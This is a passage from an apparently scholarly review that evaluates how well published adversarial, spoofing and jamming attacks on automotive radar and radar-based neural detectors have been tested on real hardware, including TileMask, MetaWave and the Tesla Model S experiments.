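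At 100 km/h, braking at the same rate takes 48 metres. RODNet's field of view ends at 25 metres, so it could not prevent a collision at that speed with or without an attack. The experiment provides no evidence about hiding a car at motorway distances.

### How much 2,316 frames prove

The frames within a run are not independent, because neighbouring outputs of RODNet share most of their input. A run of 58 frames contains only three full 16-frame sequences that don't overlap. All 40 runs also used the same radar, the same two cars and the same objects.

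Counting each run as a single trial gives a sounder estimate. The car stayed hidden beyond 8 metres in all 40 runs, so the true share of such runs is at least 93%, with 95% confidence. This still assumes that the runs are independent, and it applies only to further drives with the same equipment.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that a car might dismiss the few detections at close range as false alarms. That is plausible if the detections are scattered. But neighbouring outputs share so much input that the four detections in a run may well have been consecutive, and a tracker is more likely to accept consecutive detections. The road test included no tracker, braking system or other sensor.

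### Road results and simulated results

The paper mixes physical and digital tests, sometimes within one comparison. The table separates them.

| Test | Kind of evidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Honda sedan, four places | Road | 0.91 to 0.96 |
| Honda sedan, by distance | Road | 0.80 at 2–8 m, 1.00 at 8–20 m |
| Nissan sedan with the Honda's objects | Road | 0.88 |
| Pedestrian with specially designed objects | Road | 0.95 |
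| Honda sedan, 200 backgrounds | Simulated | 0.92 |
| Five other targets, each with its own objects | Simulated | 0.89 to 0.94 |
| Two other sedans with the Honda's objects | Simulated | 0.85 and 0.89 |
| SUV with the Honda's objects | Simulated | 0.38 |
| Spoofing signal, for comparison | Added numerically to received signals | 0.15 |
| Three other networks, each with its own objects | Not stated | 0.85 to 0.95 |
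| Three other networks with RODNet's objects | Not stated | 0.50 to 0.72 |
| Four networks after defensive retraining | Simulated | 0.30 to 0.46 |

The close match between 0.93 on the road and 0.92 in simulation is the most useful result here for judging simulators. Some loss on hardware was likely because a search can exploit simulator errors. Averaging over many conditions and the attack's simple physical cause probably limited that loss.

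The success rate is also a coarse measure of that loss, because it records only whether the network's confidence fell below the detection threshold. The network's average confidence was 0.12 in the frames where it missed the Honda. If the threshold was well above this, the objects could have been noticeably weaker on the road than in simulation without changing the success rate. A comparison of confidence scores or echo strengths would have shown any such difference. The road tests also covered only two designs, one for a sedan and one for a pedestrian, and the paper does not mention whether any others failed.

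### Other vehicles and other networks

On the road, the Honda's objects hid a Nissan sedan in 88% of 1,186 frames, recorded over 20 runs. Zhu and colleagues do not report how often the network detected the Nissan without the objects, so their effect is less certain than for the Honda.

Objects designed for the SUV reached 0.93 in simulation, against 0.38 for those designed for the Honda, so the low figure for the SUV does not mean that SUVs are hard to hide. The design evidently depends on the vehicle's shape, and an attacker would have to know roughly what kind of vehicle would carry it.

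The attack transferred less well to other networks than between sedans. Objects designed for RODNet reached 0.65 against RODNet-hgwi, 0.50 against RODCSN and 0.72 against SENet, while objects designed for each of those networks reached 0.87, 0.85 and 0.95. Zhu and colleagues present this transfer as a route to black-box attacks. But RODNet-hgwi is a version of RODNet, and SENet took third place in a 2021 contest built around CRUW. An attacker facing a car maker's own network, trained on private data from another radar, would have much less information about the target.

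### The comparison with spoofing

The success rates of 0.93 for TileMask and 0.15 for spoofing are hard to compare because they come from different kinds of test. The spoofing method, by Nallabolu and Li, uses a transmitter to place a strong false echo near the real car, so that a radar that picks the strongest reflection in an area reports the false object instead. Zhu and colleagues computed this signal and added it to the received data rather than transmitting it.

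Nallabolu and Li had also designed their signal for another type of detector, whereas TileMask was found by a search with full access to RODNet. The comparison shows that a strong false echo doesn't reliably hide a car from RODNet. It gives little evidence about how well a spoofing signal optimised against RODNet would work, and none about whether RODNet would report the false object as an additional car.

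Two plain metal boards at random positions and angles gave a success rate of 7%, hardly more than the 5% of frames in which RODNet misses the car anyway. Optimising the boards raised the rate to 30%. Adding metal to a car is therefore not enough to hide it. Zhu and colleagues attribute RODNet's vulnerability to its reliance on a few areas of the car, mostly near the parts that return strong echoes.

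### Retraining as a defence

The team based their proposed defence on that explanation. During retraining, they added simulated cars to the data, randomly changed the strength of the echoes from the most important areas, and penalised the network for depending on those areas. In simulation, this reduced the attack's average success rate against RODNet from 92% to 34%.

The paper's text gives a range of 30% to 40% for all the retrained networks, but its table lists 46% for SENet. The paper also does not report how well the retrained networks detect ordinary cars, and retraining might not be worthwhile if they miss more of those cars.

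The 34% miss rate is an average over frames, so it doesn't show whether the misses were scattered or consecutive. A tracker can bridge scattered gaps, but consecutive misses could hide the car for a third of the approach.

### A later test by the same team

*TileMask* does not show how the attack would affect a conventional detector. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, cautions that the attack may not work on radar detectors that don't use a neural network.

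Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, tested such a detector with a different attack. All six researchers had worked on TileMask, and they used the same car and radar model, but this time CFAR decided whether the radar had found the target. Drones carried two plain reflective surfaces that deflected the radar's signal away from the receiver. The same objects were also meant to deceive a camera and a lidar.

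As the distance to the target car fell from 30 metres to 5 metres, the radar detected the car in all 343 frames without the attack and in none of the 351 frames with it. The radar also failed to detect the car in any of 138 frames when the reflective surfaces were attached to the car instead of to drones. The team drove at four speeds between 5 and 20 miles per hour and found little difference in how often the combined system detected the car.

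The complete absence of radar detections at close range is surprising because an echo from an object of fixed size is about 1,300 times stronger at 5 metres than at 30. Surfaces that barely hide a car at 30 metres should stop hiding it well before the distance shrinks to 5 metres. The car's own reflections may have raised the CFAR threshold, since a nearby car fills several neighbouring cells. TileMask, by contrast, became less effective at close range.

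In the 2024 study, Zhu and colleagues also simulated the vehicle's response by feeding the perception results into the planning software of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving platform. Without the attack, the simulated car stopped 8 metres behind the target, but with the attack it collided in both scenes. The experiment shows how the planner would respond to those inputs, but it did not test braking in a real car. The camera and lidar had also missed the target in most frames, so the collisions cannot be attributed to the radar alone.

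The effect of attacking radar alone varies greatly between fusion systems. In simulated tests on seven systems, Zhu and colleagues estimated how far an attack on each sensor could shift the final confidence. Among the systems that use radar, its share of the total effect ranged from 9% for HD-FPNet to 99% for RRPN. The low figure is consistent with the results of Zhou and colleagues, whose camera-radar detectors lost little accuracy when most radar points disappeared. For a system like RRPN, hiding a car from the radar could be nearly enough to hide it from the whole system.

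No independent team appears to have repeated either road test, and neither attack has a published test on a different radar model.

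## Tests over the air on boards, commercial radars and cars

TileMask changed the objects in front of the radar. Most other physical tests used a transmitter, often against a radar quite unlike those in production cars.

*Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (Komissarov and Wool, 2021) and *MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023) tested their attacks on software-defined radios, which are general-purpose radios controlled by a computer, instead of car radars. These radios operated far below the 76–81 GHz band of current car radars. Both studies belong at level 3 of the validation scale.

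Four teams reached level 4 by attacking real millimetre-wave radars whose raw output they could read. Their papers are *Who is in Control?* (Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020), *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (Ordean and Garcia, 2022), *mmSpoof* (Vennam, Jain and colleagues) and *MetaWave* (Chen, Li and colleagues). A team led by Wenyuan Xu reached level 5 in 2016 by attacking the production radar of a Tesla Model S.

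| Test | Level | Victim radar | Distance and motion | What the attacker knew | Amount of testing | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komissarov and Wool | 3 | Software radio, 1 GHz | Cables standing in for 60 m, no motion | Radar settings, true distance and speed | 15 runs of each of two scenarios | Distance and speed |
| Hunt and colleagues | 3 | Software radio, 1.5 GHz | 15 m apart and parked, then two moving cars | Nothing at first; settings learned by listening | 600 trials and several case studies | CFAR detections |
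| Ordean and Garcia | 4 | INRAS Radarbook 2, 77 GHz | 4 m, no motion | Chirp settings, but not their timing | One pair of radars | CFAR detections and angle |
| Vennam and colleagues | 4 | INRAS Radarbook2, 24 GHz | 30–100 m parked, then a moving car and a robot | Nothing at first; settings estimated | Over 400 data points with the moving car | Distance and speed |
| Chen and colleagues | 4 | Low-cost module, 24 GHz | Obstacle at 4 m by default | Frequency and bandwidth, but not the software | 17 objects, 20 environments | Distance, angle and speed |
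| Sun and colleagues | 4, with simulated driving | Texas Instruments IWR6843, 60 GHz | Car at about 16 km/h, transmitters at the roadside | Radar type and settings | Five driving scenarios | Point cloud, then driving decisions |
| Tesla Model S | 5 | Bosch production radar, 76–77 GHz | 2–3 m, no motion | Frequency band and signal pattern, measured beforehand | Many repeats, no count | Car symbol on the dashboard |

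In the six studies at levels 3 and 4, conventional signal processing produced the detections. Unlike TileMask, none of them tested a neural network on radar data. The Tesla's software is closed, so outsiders cannot tell how it produced the symbol on the dashboard.

### Software radios at 1 and 1.5 GHz

A radar's software can easily reject a false object that comes closer while its measured speed stays at zero. Komissarov and Wool therefore set out to fake distance and speed together. Their imagined attacker drives ahead of the victim and makes its own car appear to brake hard or accelerate away. In the braking test, the measured distance fell from 60 metres to zero in about 3.5 seconds, while the measured speed changed by 10 metres per second each second, as in a real emergency stop. The distance errors were about as large as the victim radar's range resolution, which its bandwidth limited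 to 5.4 metres.

The set-up made this easier in several ways. The two radios never moved relative to each other, so the attacker did not have to correct for real motion. The cables carried no echoes from the road or other cars. Faking a speed also requires controlling phase, which timing errors disturb much less at 1 GHz. An error of one picosecond shifts the phase by 0.4 degrees at that frequency and by 28 degrees at 77 GHz.

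Graff and Humphreys (2023) explain in *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks* that moving to millimetre waves is hard because the attacker has to estimate the victim's signal very precisely and keep correcting for clock errors and relative motion. This is especially difficult with off-the-shelf radar equipment. They tested their own method for doing this only in simulation.

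Hunt and colleagues built a system that can attack a radar without knowing its settings in advance. The system estimates them from a few frames of the radar's signal. It can then add false objects, hide real ones, or do both at once so that an object seems to move. But they ran the physical tests at 1.5 GHz, using USRP B210 radios that tune only from 70 MHz to 6 GHz.

Of the 600 physical trials, 500 tested how well the attacker estimated the victim's settings, and 100 tested how accurately it placed false objects. In 90% of the placement trials, the false object appeared within 9.67 metres of the intended distance, and in 90% its speed was within 1.80 metres per second of the intended speed. The paper's introduction gives smaller errors of 1.09 metres and 0.12 metres per second, but these come from simulations of a full-scale radar. The prototype could control its timing only to about 40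 nanoseconds, which corresponds to 6 metres.

In the test with two moving cars, the attacker drove ahead at 13 metres per second and the victim followed at 4.5. The attacker's car was pulling away, but the victim's detections showed a car approaching. The real car reappeared only when the attack ended. In another test, the two radios were parked 15 metres apart while a third car drove away from the victim. This car vanished from the victim's detections at a distance of 50 metres, as soon as the attack began. The victim radio only recorded its signals, and a computer processed them afterwards, so the victim's car could not have reacted.

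These tests are good evidence about the logic of the attack for 77 GHz radars, because that logic does not depend on a particular carrier frequency. They show that a computer in a moving car can learn another radar's timing by listening, predict when the next frame will start, and respond while the distance between the cars changes. They also show that deliberate clutter can push a CFAR threshold above the echo of a real car outdoors.

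But the tests are poor evidence about the radio hardware. The wavelength at 1.5 GHz is 20 centimetres, 51 times that at 77 GHz, so the same movement or clock error would shift the phase 51 times as far on a current car radar. A timing error of 40 nanoseconds moves a false object by about one range cell in the prototype, but by 40 cells in a radar with 1 GHz of bandwidth. A car also reflects 20-centimetre waves differently from 4-millimetre waves. The tests did not cover direction, because Hunt and colleagues assume the attacker is already at the angle where the false object should appear.

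Hunt and colleagues expect better equipment to close the gap, but the hardware to convert signals to and from the 77 GHz band would cost tens of thousands of dollars. So far, they have only simulated that case.

### Development platforms at 24 to 77 GHz

Ordean and Garcia attacked a radar at a frequency car radars use, but under easy conditions. The attacker and victim were identical Radarbook 2 units 4 metres apart, and the victim measured distances only up to 6 metres. The Radarbook 2 is an open measuring instrument, not a production radar. Ordean and Garcia call it "automotive-grade" because the car industry uses it as a reference for calibrating and testing driver-assistance systems.

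The attacker knew the victim's chirp settings but not when each chirp would start. False objects still appeared and seemed to move. In a preliminary test, a cable synchronised the two units, but their internal clocks still drifted apart and needed regular correction.

The victim radar's settings differed from those of a radar on the road. Its chirps were about 13 times as long as the 40-microsecond example in the first section, so it could measure speed unambiguously only up to about 1.9 metres per second, a fast walking pace. It identified objects by distance and angle. The test therefore does not show whether the false objects would have had believable speeds in traffic.

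Ordean and Garcia also used noise to hide real objects. Cell-averaging CFAR, described in the first section, missed all of them. Ordered-statistic CFAR, which ranks the neighbouring cells by strength and uses one of the ranked values instead of the average, still detected a corner reflector. Hunt and colleagues tested their hiding attack only against cell-averaging CFAR.

This experiment ran the cell-averaging version with a false-alarm probability of 0.39. By the formula in the first section, that puts the threshold at only 0.95 times the neighbours' average power, compared with 12.5 times in the example there. Nearly two fifths of the cells that contain only noise would then count as detections, which is hard to reconcile with a published example that shows just one detected object. Perhaps the software applied the factor to decibel values instead of power. Either way, the hiding result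 may not hold for a radar with a conventional threshold.

The "commercial radars" in the abstract of *mmSpoof* are also a development platform. Vennam and colleagues used a Radarbook2 from the same maker, but at 24 GHz, an older car-radar band. The device is commercial in the sense that anyone can buy it, but it is not a production radar.

Their attack device alters the victim's own signal and sends it back, so it does not have to synchronise with the radar. It worked at much greater distances than those in the other tests at this level. When everything was parked, the distances were 30 to 100 metres. The researchers treat the parked setup as equivalent to two cars driving at the same speed, although real cars never hold their distance that exactly. For the moving test, they put the radar on a Toyota Camry and the attack device on a tripod, which represents a roadside attacker better than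 a car ahead. They also mounted the radar on a robot to make repeatable runs at 20 to 35 metres.

*mmSpoof* reports median "success rates" of 98.23% for distance and 97.34% for speed with the moving car. These rates are 100% minus the relative error, so 98.23% means that a false shift of 30 metres was typically off by about half a metre. The attack was therefore precise when it worked, but the rates don't measure how often it failed and shouldn't be compared with TileMask's 93%. The researchers also removed outliers from at least one of the published distance curves.

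MetaWave uses passive tags, so the attacker needs no electronics. Chen and colleagues made the tags from cheap materials that absorb the radar's signal, reflect it or change its polarisation. They tested the tags on a radar module that cost less than $300. The attack succeeded in 97% of trials targeting distance, 96% targeting angle and 91% targeting speed.

The thresholds for success were low. A distance trial counted as a success if the radar missed the object or was wrong by more than 0.9 metres, and a speed trial did if the error exceeded 0.19 metres per second (0.7 km/h). A speed error that small would hardly matter to a car, but the median speed error was much larger, at 2.5 metres per second.

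The short distance is a bigger problem for applying the results to roads. A car at 50 km/h covers 4 metres in 0.3 seconds, so it would have to detect the obstacle much earlier to stop. The tags also have to cover at least 20% to 40% of the object's area as seen by the radar, which is 0.5 to 1.1 square metres for the back of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high.

Chen and colleagues' attack worked in fewer than 5% of trials when they placed tags by intuition, and in more than 99% when they used tags optimised in a simulator. The tests of plain metal boards in *TileMask* also suggest that optimisation makes attacks more effective.

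Sun and colleagues came closest to testing a whole vehicle. They mounted a 60 GHz radar on the roof of a self-driving Lincoln MKZ and drove through an open car park, while roadside transmitters created false obstacles or changed the apparent position of real ones. Current car radars use a different frequency band.

The team then passed the radar's detections to the Apollo driving software. Apollo kept the car waiting at a green light because of a false obstacle 13 metres ahead. In other scenarios it braked hard from 50 km/h for one at 27 metres and changed lanes to avoid another. That speed was about three times the real Lincoln's in the car park. Only the simulated car reacted, as in the TileMask team's later Apollo test. On the road, the Lincoln's cameras and lidar would also have supplied data.

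Komissarov and Wool also object that Sun and colleagues faked movement by changing the false object's distance over time, which a radar could detect by comparing that change with its separate speed measurement. Sun and colleagues do describe a way to fake speed, but they present their driving scenarios in terms of distance and angle, so it is unclear whether the false obstacles in those scenarios had matching speeds.

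### The Tesla experiments

Xu's team parked a Tesla Model S two to three metres from a cart full of equipment. When they put the car in Drive, its radar switched on and the dashboard showed the cart as a car. The symbol vanished as soon as the team turned on a transmitter in the radar's frequency band, and came back when they turned it off. They repeated this many times, with Autopilot on and off, and always got the same result.

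An attempt to fake the distance was less convincing. The radar transmits for only a small part of the time, so the team did not expect to hit the right moment. They saw periodic changes in the displayed distance but could not control them. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* describes the results more strongly, saying that attacks validated on a Tesla Model S made the radar detect obstacles that didn't exist or ignore real ones.

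The jamming result is valuable because the radar was a production unit, but its closed firmware makes the result hard to explain. The interference may have overloaded the receiver or raised the detection threshold. The radar may also have detected the interference and reported a fault, or later software may have dropped the object. All of these would look the same on the dashboard. Jamming worked over a greater distance and a wider angle with Autopilot on, and the team could only suspect that Autopilot used different thresholds.

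A dashboard symbol reflects more of the car's processing than a raw detection does. But neither the car nor the cart moved, so the test did not show whether a Tesla would have driven into the obstacle. The same project made a self-parking Tesla hit obstacles by jamming its ultrasonic sensors rather than its radar. According to Teslarati's *Researchers ‘hack’ Tesla Autopilot sensors with jamming device*, Xu said an attack on the radar "would require some effort" because the signal has to strike it at the right angle.

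### Recording the attack and simulating the rest

In *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of close-range imaging that airports use to screen passengers. They combined hardware and simulation in a way that automotive researchers could copy. They write that only a few papers have demonstrated attacks on real FMCW radars, all with custom-built equipment and simple targets.

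They used two Texas Instruments boards in the 76–81 GHz band. One scanned an object from 31,250 positions at a distance of 23 centimetres, and the other transmitted the attack signal. To isolate that signal, they recorded first without the attack and then with it, matched the two recordings in strength and timing, and subtracted the first from the second. This gave them about 40,000 attack waveforms, not many more than one full scan requires.

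The team did the rest in simulation, attacking ten algorithms that turn radar signals into images, with 100 combinations of a real object and a desired false image for each. To make an object vanish, the attack needed on average 0.23 times the power of the radar's own signal against the five classical algorithms, and 4.6 times against the five that use machine learning. Dorje and colleagues conclude that the learned algorithms are more robust. But three of those five worked only on simulated data, so part of the difference may come from the inputs.

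Recorded waveforms contain the noise of a real transmitter and the effects of real antennas, which a purely digital attack leaves out. However, synchronising the two boards was difficult, and the team often needed many attempts to record one usable waveform. Because the simulations start from the attempts that worked, they can estimate what a well-timed attack would do, but not how often an attacker would get the timing right. Like other edits to stored samples, they also leave out receiver overload.

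A team could record interference on a radar development board and add it to thousands of frames of raw samples from the same kind of board with the same settings. The team would then need only one afternoon of measurements to compare many detectors.

Digital tests that ignore timing can make an attack look more effective than it would be in real time. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) shows this for radio fingerprinting, which identifies transmitters by small flaws in their signals and involves neither cars nor radar. In its experiments, a real-time attacker first had to detect a transmission and align with it, so the start of every message arrived unaltered and the attack worked less well than one that covered the whole message. Raising the attacker's power brought the result close to that of the full attack.

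Komissarov and Wool's attacker has the same problem, because it needs the first chirps of each frame to synchronise. They suggest that a radar could look for a few unusually weak chirps as a sign of an attack.

### What keeps tests off public roads

Radio regulators generally prohibit deliberate interference, so using a transmitter to attack a test car beside a public road could be illegal. The transmitter could also disturb the radars of passing cars. A closed site or a shielded hall reduces both problems but removes the traffic that would make the test realistic. Passive objects such as MetaWave's tags transmit nothing, so they are easier to test outdoors.

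Safety limits how fast researchers can drive in these tests. Sun and colleagues therefore ran theirs in a car park at about 16 km/h and tested the dangerous driving decisions in software. Tests that hide an obstacle from the radar are the riskiest, because a successful attack may end in a collision.

High equipment costs lead researchers to test at lower frequencies. To work at 77 GHz, Hunt and colleagues would have needed converters costing tens of thousands of dollars. They would also have needed a digitiser that takes at least four billion samples a second to capture the full 4 GHz of bandwidth that a car radar can use.

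The closed firmware that hid the cause of the Tesla result also keeps outsiders from testing defences on production radars. On their open platform, Hunt and colleagues could reprogram the victim radar to start each frame at a slightly random time, which they say no commercial millimetre-wave radar allows. With this change, the attacker could no longer place false objects accurately, but it could still hide a real car by spreading clutter over a wide range of distances and speeds.

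### What a car-park test can establish

An attack that fails on a slow car in a nearly empty car park, with the transmitter where the researchers want it, is unlikely to work in traffic. Success in a car park is weaker evidence of how the attack would perform in traffic, but it does show that the signal reaches the radar with enough power and that the attack still works as distances and angles change.

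Low speed affects some parts of the test more than others. Keeping a false object at the right distance should not be much harder at motorway speed. The attackers' tracking radar in Sun and colleagues' test updated the victim's position every 4.45 milliseconds. In that time, a car moves 2 centimetres at 16 km/h and 13 centimetres at 108 km/h, both well below the victim radar's range resolution of half a metre.

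The time available for an attack shrinks far more at higher speeds. A car travelling at 16 km/h takes 9 seconds to cover the last 40 metres to a roadside transmitter, compared with 1.3 seconds at 108 km/h. An attack that needs several seconds to work out the radar's signal timing could therefore succeed in every car-park test and still be too slow on a motorway.

Researchers can also run a level 5 test in a car park. They can mount a production radar on a stand, log its output, and randomize the order of runs with and without the attack. They would not need firmware access to see whether the radar reports a false object or loses a real one.

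Researchers can even run level 6 tests of attacks that create false obstacles, if they do so at low speed in an empty car park, where unnecessary braking endangers nobody outside the car. To test attacks that hide real obstacles, they could use the soft dummy cars that safety testers already use in emergency-braking trials.

The reported number of runs should include failures. If an attack succeeds in all of 30 independent runs, the lower bound on its success rate is 90% at 95% confidence. Another 30 successes with the same radar would raise that bound only to 95%. Doing the second 30 runs on a different radar model would show whether the attack works on more than one radar.

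## How many published attacks were tested on real radars

Of the eight radar studies reviewed by Khan and colleagues, as many as seven or as few as none were tested on real radars, depending on what counts as a real radar. The review's table lists real-world conditions for seven. One of those seven probably attacked only recorded data, and none attacked a production radar.

### How the reviews chose their studies

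Khan and colleagues searched Google Scholar, IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library and other databases, then followed citations in both directions. Their search string required "autonomous vehicle" or "self-driving" together with a phrase such as "sensor spoofing" or "radar spoofing". They found 124 candidates, discarded 46 after reading titles and abstracts and another 30 after reading the full texts, and kept 48 studies from 2019 to 2025. Of these, 17 target cameras, 17 target lidar, seven target radar and seven target systems that combine sensors. The 2024 drone study by Zhu and colleagues, which is in the last group, also attacks radar.

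*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) is a broader review, covering attacks and defences for cars, ground robots and drones published from 2015 to 2025. The researchers searched 27 named conferences and journals in security, software, machine learning and robotics, added relevant papers from elsewhere, and selected 121 papers in total.

Their main table sorts attacks into 34 types, four of which concern radar. It cites five studies for those four types. Four of the studies also appear in the review by Khan and colleagues, and the fifth is the 2016 Tesla test. The table also includes the drone study, but lists it only as an attack on camera and lidar. Together, the two reviews' attack tables contain nine studies that attacked radar.

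### What a real-world mark means

Khan and colleagues conclude that most of the attacks they reviewed were tested digitally or in simulation. They report that only 15 of the 48 papers (31%) include real-world testing, but seven of the eight radar studies are marked as including it.

Part of the contrast comes from the other 40 studies, many of which attack cameras or lidar. The table lists the public driving dataset KITTI in many rows, but none of the radar rows lists RADIATE, CARRADA or nuScenes. Hardware may be the easier choice for a team with a new radar transmitter, because the processed points in nuScenes are of little use to it and some radar modules are cheap.

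The review's text and table also disagree. More than 15 rows of the table are marked as real-world, so either the text uses a stricter definition or one of the two is wrong. The real-world column records the time of day and the weather, with a question mark where the reviewers found no such information, so it does not show whether anyone attacked a working sensor.

The study by Hadad and colleagues shows the problem. Its row has a real-world mark, no simulator and a "custom radar dataset", but the results in its abstract concern changes to point clouds. The team most likely recorded real traffic with a real radar and altered the data afterwards, which is level 1 on the validation scale. If so, the marks describe the conditions during recording. Khan and colleagues nevertheless classify the attack as signal spoofing by radio.

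The table instead understates the hardware testing by Komissarov and Wool, whose row has a question mark for real-world conditions. The legend lists software-defined radio under simulation, along with programs such as MATLAB, but the two radios they used were real electronics. Hunt and colleagues also used software-defined radios, and their row has entries under both simulation and the real world.

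The dataset column can also mislead. For TileMask, it lists SemanticKITTI, a lidar dataset, but omits CRUW, the public radar dataset used to train the attacked detector. The SemanticKITTI entry probably refers to the lidar scans that supplied the simulated backgrounds.

The row for Nallabolu and Li is harder to interpret. Its real-world mark suggests a hardware test, but the row also lists two signal simulators and does not identify the radar or its frequency. The count for the eight studies could therefore be off by one under several definitions.

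| What counts as a real test | Studies out of eight |
|---|---|
| A real-world mark in the review's table | 7 |
| Real electronics, including software radios and cables | 6 or 7 |
| A radar board or module attacked over the air | 4 or 5 |
| The same, in the 76–81 GHz band of current car radars | 2 or 3 |
| A production radar | 0 |

The first two rows can both give seven, but for different studies. Counting electronics adds Komissarov and Wool and drops Hadad and colleagues.

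The four confirmed studies in the third row (the driving tests by Sun and colleagues, MetaWave, TileMask and the drone study) are also not fully independent, because Chunming Qiao co-authored all of them. The two confirmed studies in the 76–81 GHz band come from largely the same team and used the same radar model. Shared equipment and experience make it easier to run a second experiment, but a mistake in the set-up could affect both.

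### Hardware or a learned detector, rarely both

The table below adds six studies from earlier sections that neither review lists among its attacks. It covers attacks on driving-related radar and leaves out gesture and activity recognition. The levels run from 1 (edited recordings) to 5 (a production radar). The last column shows which review's attack table includes each study.

| Study | Level | Attacked a learned radar detector? | Review |
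|---|---|---|---|
| Guesmi and Alouani | 1 | Yes | Neither |
| Valtl and Issakov | 1, plus a demonstrator | Yes | Neither |
| Hadad and colleagues | Probably 1 | Yes | Khan |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1 | Yes, combined with a camera | Neither |
| Graff and Humphreys | 2 | No | Neither |
| Nallabolu and Li | 2, hardware unclear | No | Khan |
| Komissarov and Wool | 3 | No | Khan |
| Hunt and colleagues | 3 | No | Both |
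| Ordean and Garcia | 4 | No | Neither |
| Vennam and colleagues | 4 | No | Neither |
| Chen and colleagues (MetaWave) | 4 | No | Both |
| Sun and colleagues | 4 | No | Both |
| Zhu and colleagues (drones) | 4 | Not in the road test | Both |
| Zhu and colleagues (TileMask) | 4 | Yes | Both |
| Tesla Model S | 5 | Unknown | Zhang |

"Learned" here covers any neural network that takes radar data as input, including classifiers and networks that output a steering value.

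Five studies in this group attacked a neural network, and of these only TileMask has a documented test on a working radar. Valtl and Issakov report a successful test on a demonstrator, which may be a second case, but it can't be placed on the scale without knowing the hardware and conditions. Nine studies attacked conventional signal processing, and at least seven of those used real electronics.

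Few attacks have been tested on both a real radar and a neural network. This is partly because of how researchers choose their targets, since a team trying to push a false echo past a detection threshold does not need a neural network. The lack of combined tests matters because an attack that works on a radar may fail on a network, and vice versa.

Doing both is hard because the network has to suit the radar it is used with. Zhu and colleagues solved this by driving with the same radar model and settings used to record their detector's training data. Khan and colleagues point to a shortage of people who combine the necessary skills, since signal processing, machine learning and automotive engineering usually belong to different research groups. They were discussing attacks on several sensors at once, but the point applies equally to radar.

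A percentage for the whole field cannot be estimated from these 15 studies. They are not a random sample, and only one clearly includes a road test of a learned detector, so a second would double that count. The results also depend on which uses of radio sensing are included. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, for example, covers gesture recognition, indoor positioning and other uses as well as driving. Including the gesture and activity studies described earlier would add more attacks on neural networks.

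### What the searches leave out

Khan and colleagues exclude the only test of a production radar, the Tesla experiments of 2016, because their coverage starts in 2019, whereas Zhang and colleagues start in 2015 and include it. The study by Zhou and colleagues appeared in 2026, after both cut-off dates.

Publication dates don't explain the other five omissions, all of which are papers from 2022 or 2023. *mmSpoof*, by Vennam and colleagues, was published at a leading security conference. Zhang and colleagues cite it in their text but leave it out of their attack table, and it is missing from the 48 studies. Its title refers to "automotive" radars and contains neither "autonomous vehicle" nor "self-driving", so the search string may have missed it. Khan and colleagues knew of Guesmi and Alouani's paper, because they cite it in their introduction, but they do not explain why it is not among the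 48.

The studies a review finds also depend on the venues it searches. Zhang and colleagues name 27 venues, none of which specialises in radar or microwave engineering. Hadad and colleagues published at a radar conference and Nallabolu and Li in a microwave journal, and neither study appears in that review's attack table. A search confined to security conferences will tend to find complete attack demonstrations, while work on waveforms and interference is more likely to appear in engineering journals.

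Omitting studies can change a review's conclusions. Khan and colleagues write that lidar and radar attacks rely on white-box assumptions, but Hunt and colleagues and Vennam and colleagues each study an attacker who starts without the victim's settings. The review includes only one of these two studies, which makes such attacks look rarer than they are.

Failed attacks are probably the largest gap. The review by Khan and colleagues included only papers with an empirical evaluation "demonstrating attack feasibility", so it would exclude even a careful study that aimed a transmitter at several production radars and fooled none of them. The Tesla team's unsuccessful attempt to control the displayed distance is on record because the same experiments produced a successful jamming attack. Even a complete list of published attacks would therefore be a poor basis for estimating how often attempts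 succeed.

### Consequences that nobody measured

The way a review cites a study can also make the study's evidence look stronger. For each attack, Zhang and colleagues draw a graph of how an error could pass from the sensor through detection, tracking and planning to the car's movement. For attacks that make radar miss an object, the path ends in a collision, and they cite the Tesla experiments and the work of Hunt and colleagues, neither of which involved a collision caused by radar.

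The graphs are expert judgements about what could happen. Two specialists drew each graph separately and then resolved their differences. Fifteen security researchers then assessed a selection. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six measures, but only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represent uncertainty.

The graphs show the conditions for harm. A radar spoofing error reaches the planner only if the car relies on radar alone. Hiding an object also requires high continuity, meaning an error in nearly every frame. Under the review's rules, continuity can be rated high only if the attack succeeds in at least 90% of frames. TileMask meets this threshold overall but would miss it at distances below 8 metres.

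Zhang and colleagues found that only four of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in their table had been evaluated with sensor fusion. In Khan and colleagues' table, three of the seven radar-only studies propose sensor fusion as a defence, but their review adds that papers proposing it generally offer no evidence that it would stop the attack they describe.

### What happens when someone repeats the attacks

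A count of hardware tests does not show whether the published successes can be reproduced. In a preliminary study reported in *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness*, Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2024) could not reproduce six of 12 published attacks on drones and other robotic vehicles. None of the 12 involved radar; they targeted satellite positioning, motion sensors, magnetic sensors, internal data lines and floor-facing cameras.

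One failure involved GPS spoofing, in which a transmitter imitates the satellites' signals. The team followed the published steps, but the drone's estimated position did not change. Its receiver also used other satellite systems, and its software checked the result against the motion sensors. The attack worked after the researchers installed a GPS-only receiver and changed the software to give its readings more weight.

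Kim and colleagues then built a tool that searches for such conditions in simulators, starting from sensor readings taken under attack. On average, an attack needed 4.4 conditions, many of which the original papers had not reported. With the conditions met and the attacks tuned, 11 of the 12 succeeded. Half of the 12 were stronger versions of known attacks that nobody had demonstrated physically, so the successes do not count as 11 hardware replications.

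They then compared the conditions with 30,059 logs from real users of two open-source control programs, which would be the most useful step to copy for radar. The two conditions for GPS spoofing held in 18,271 of the logs, or 61%. The average across all the attacks was 57%. Besides showing that an attack can work, this comparison estimates how many vehicles it could affect, at least among users of that software.

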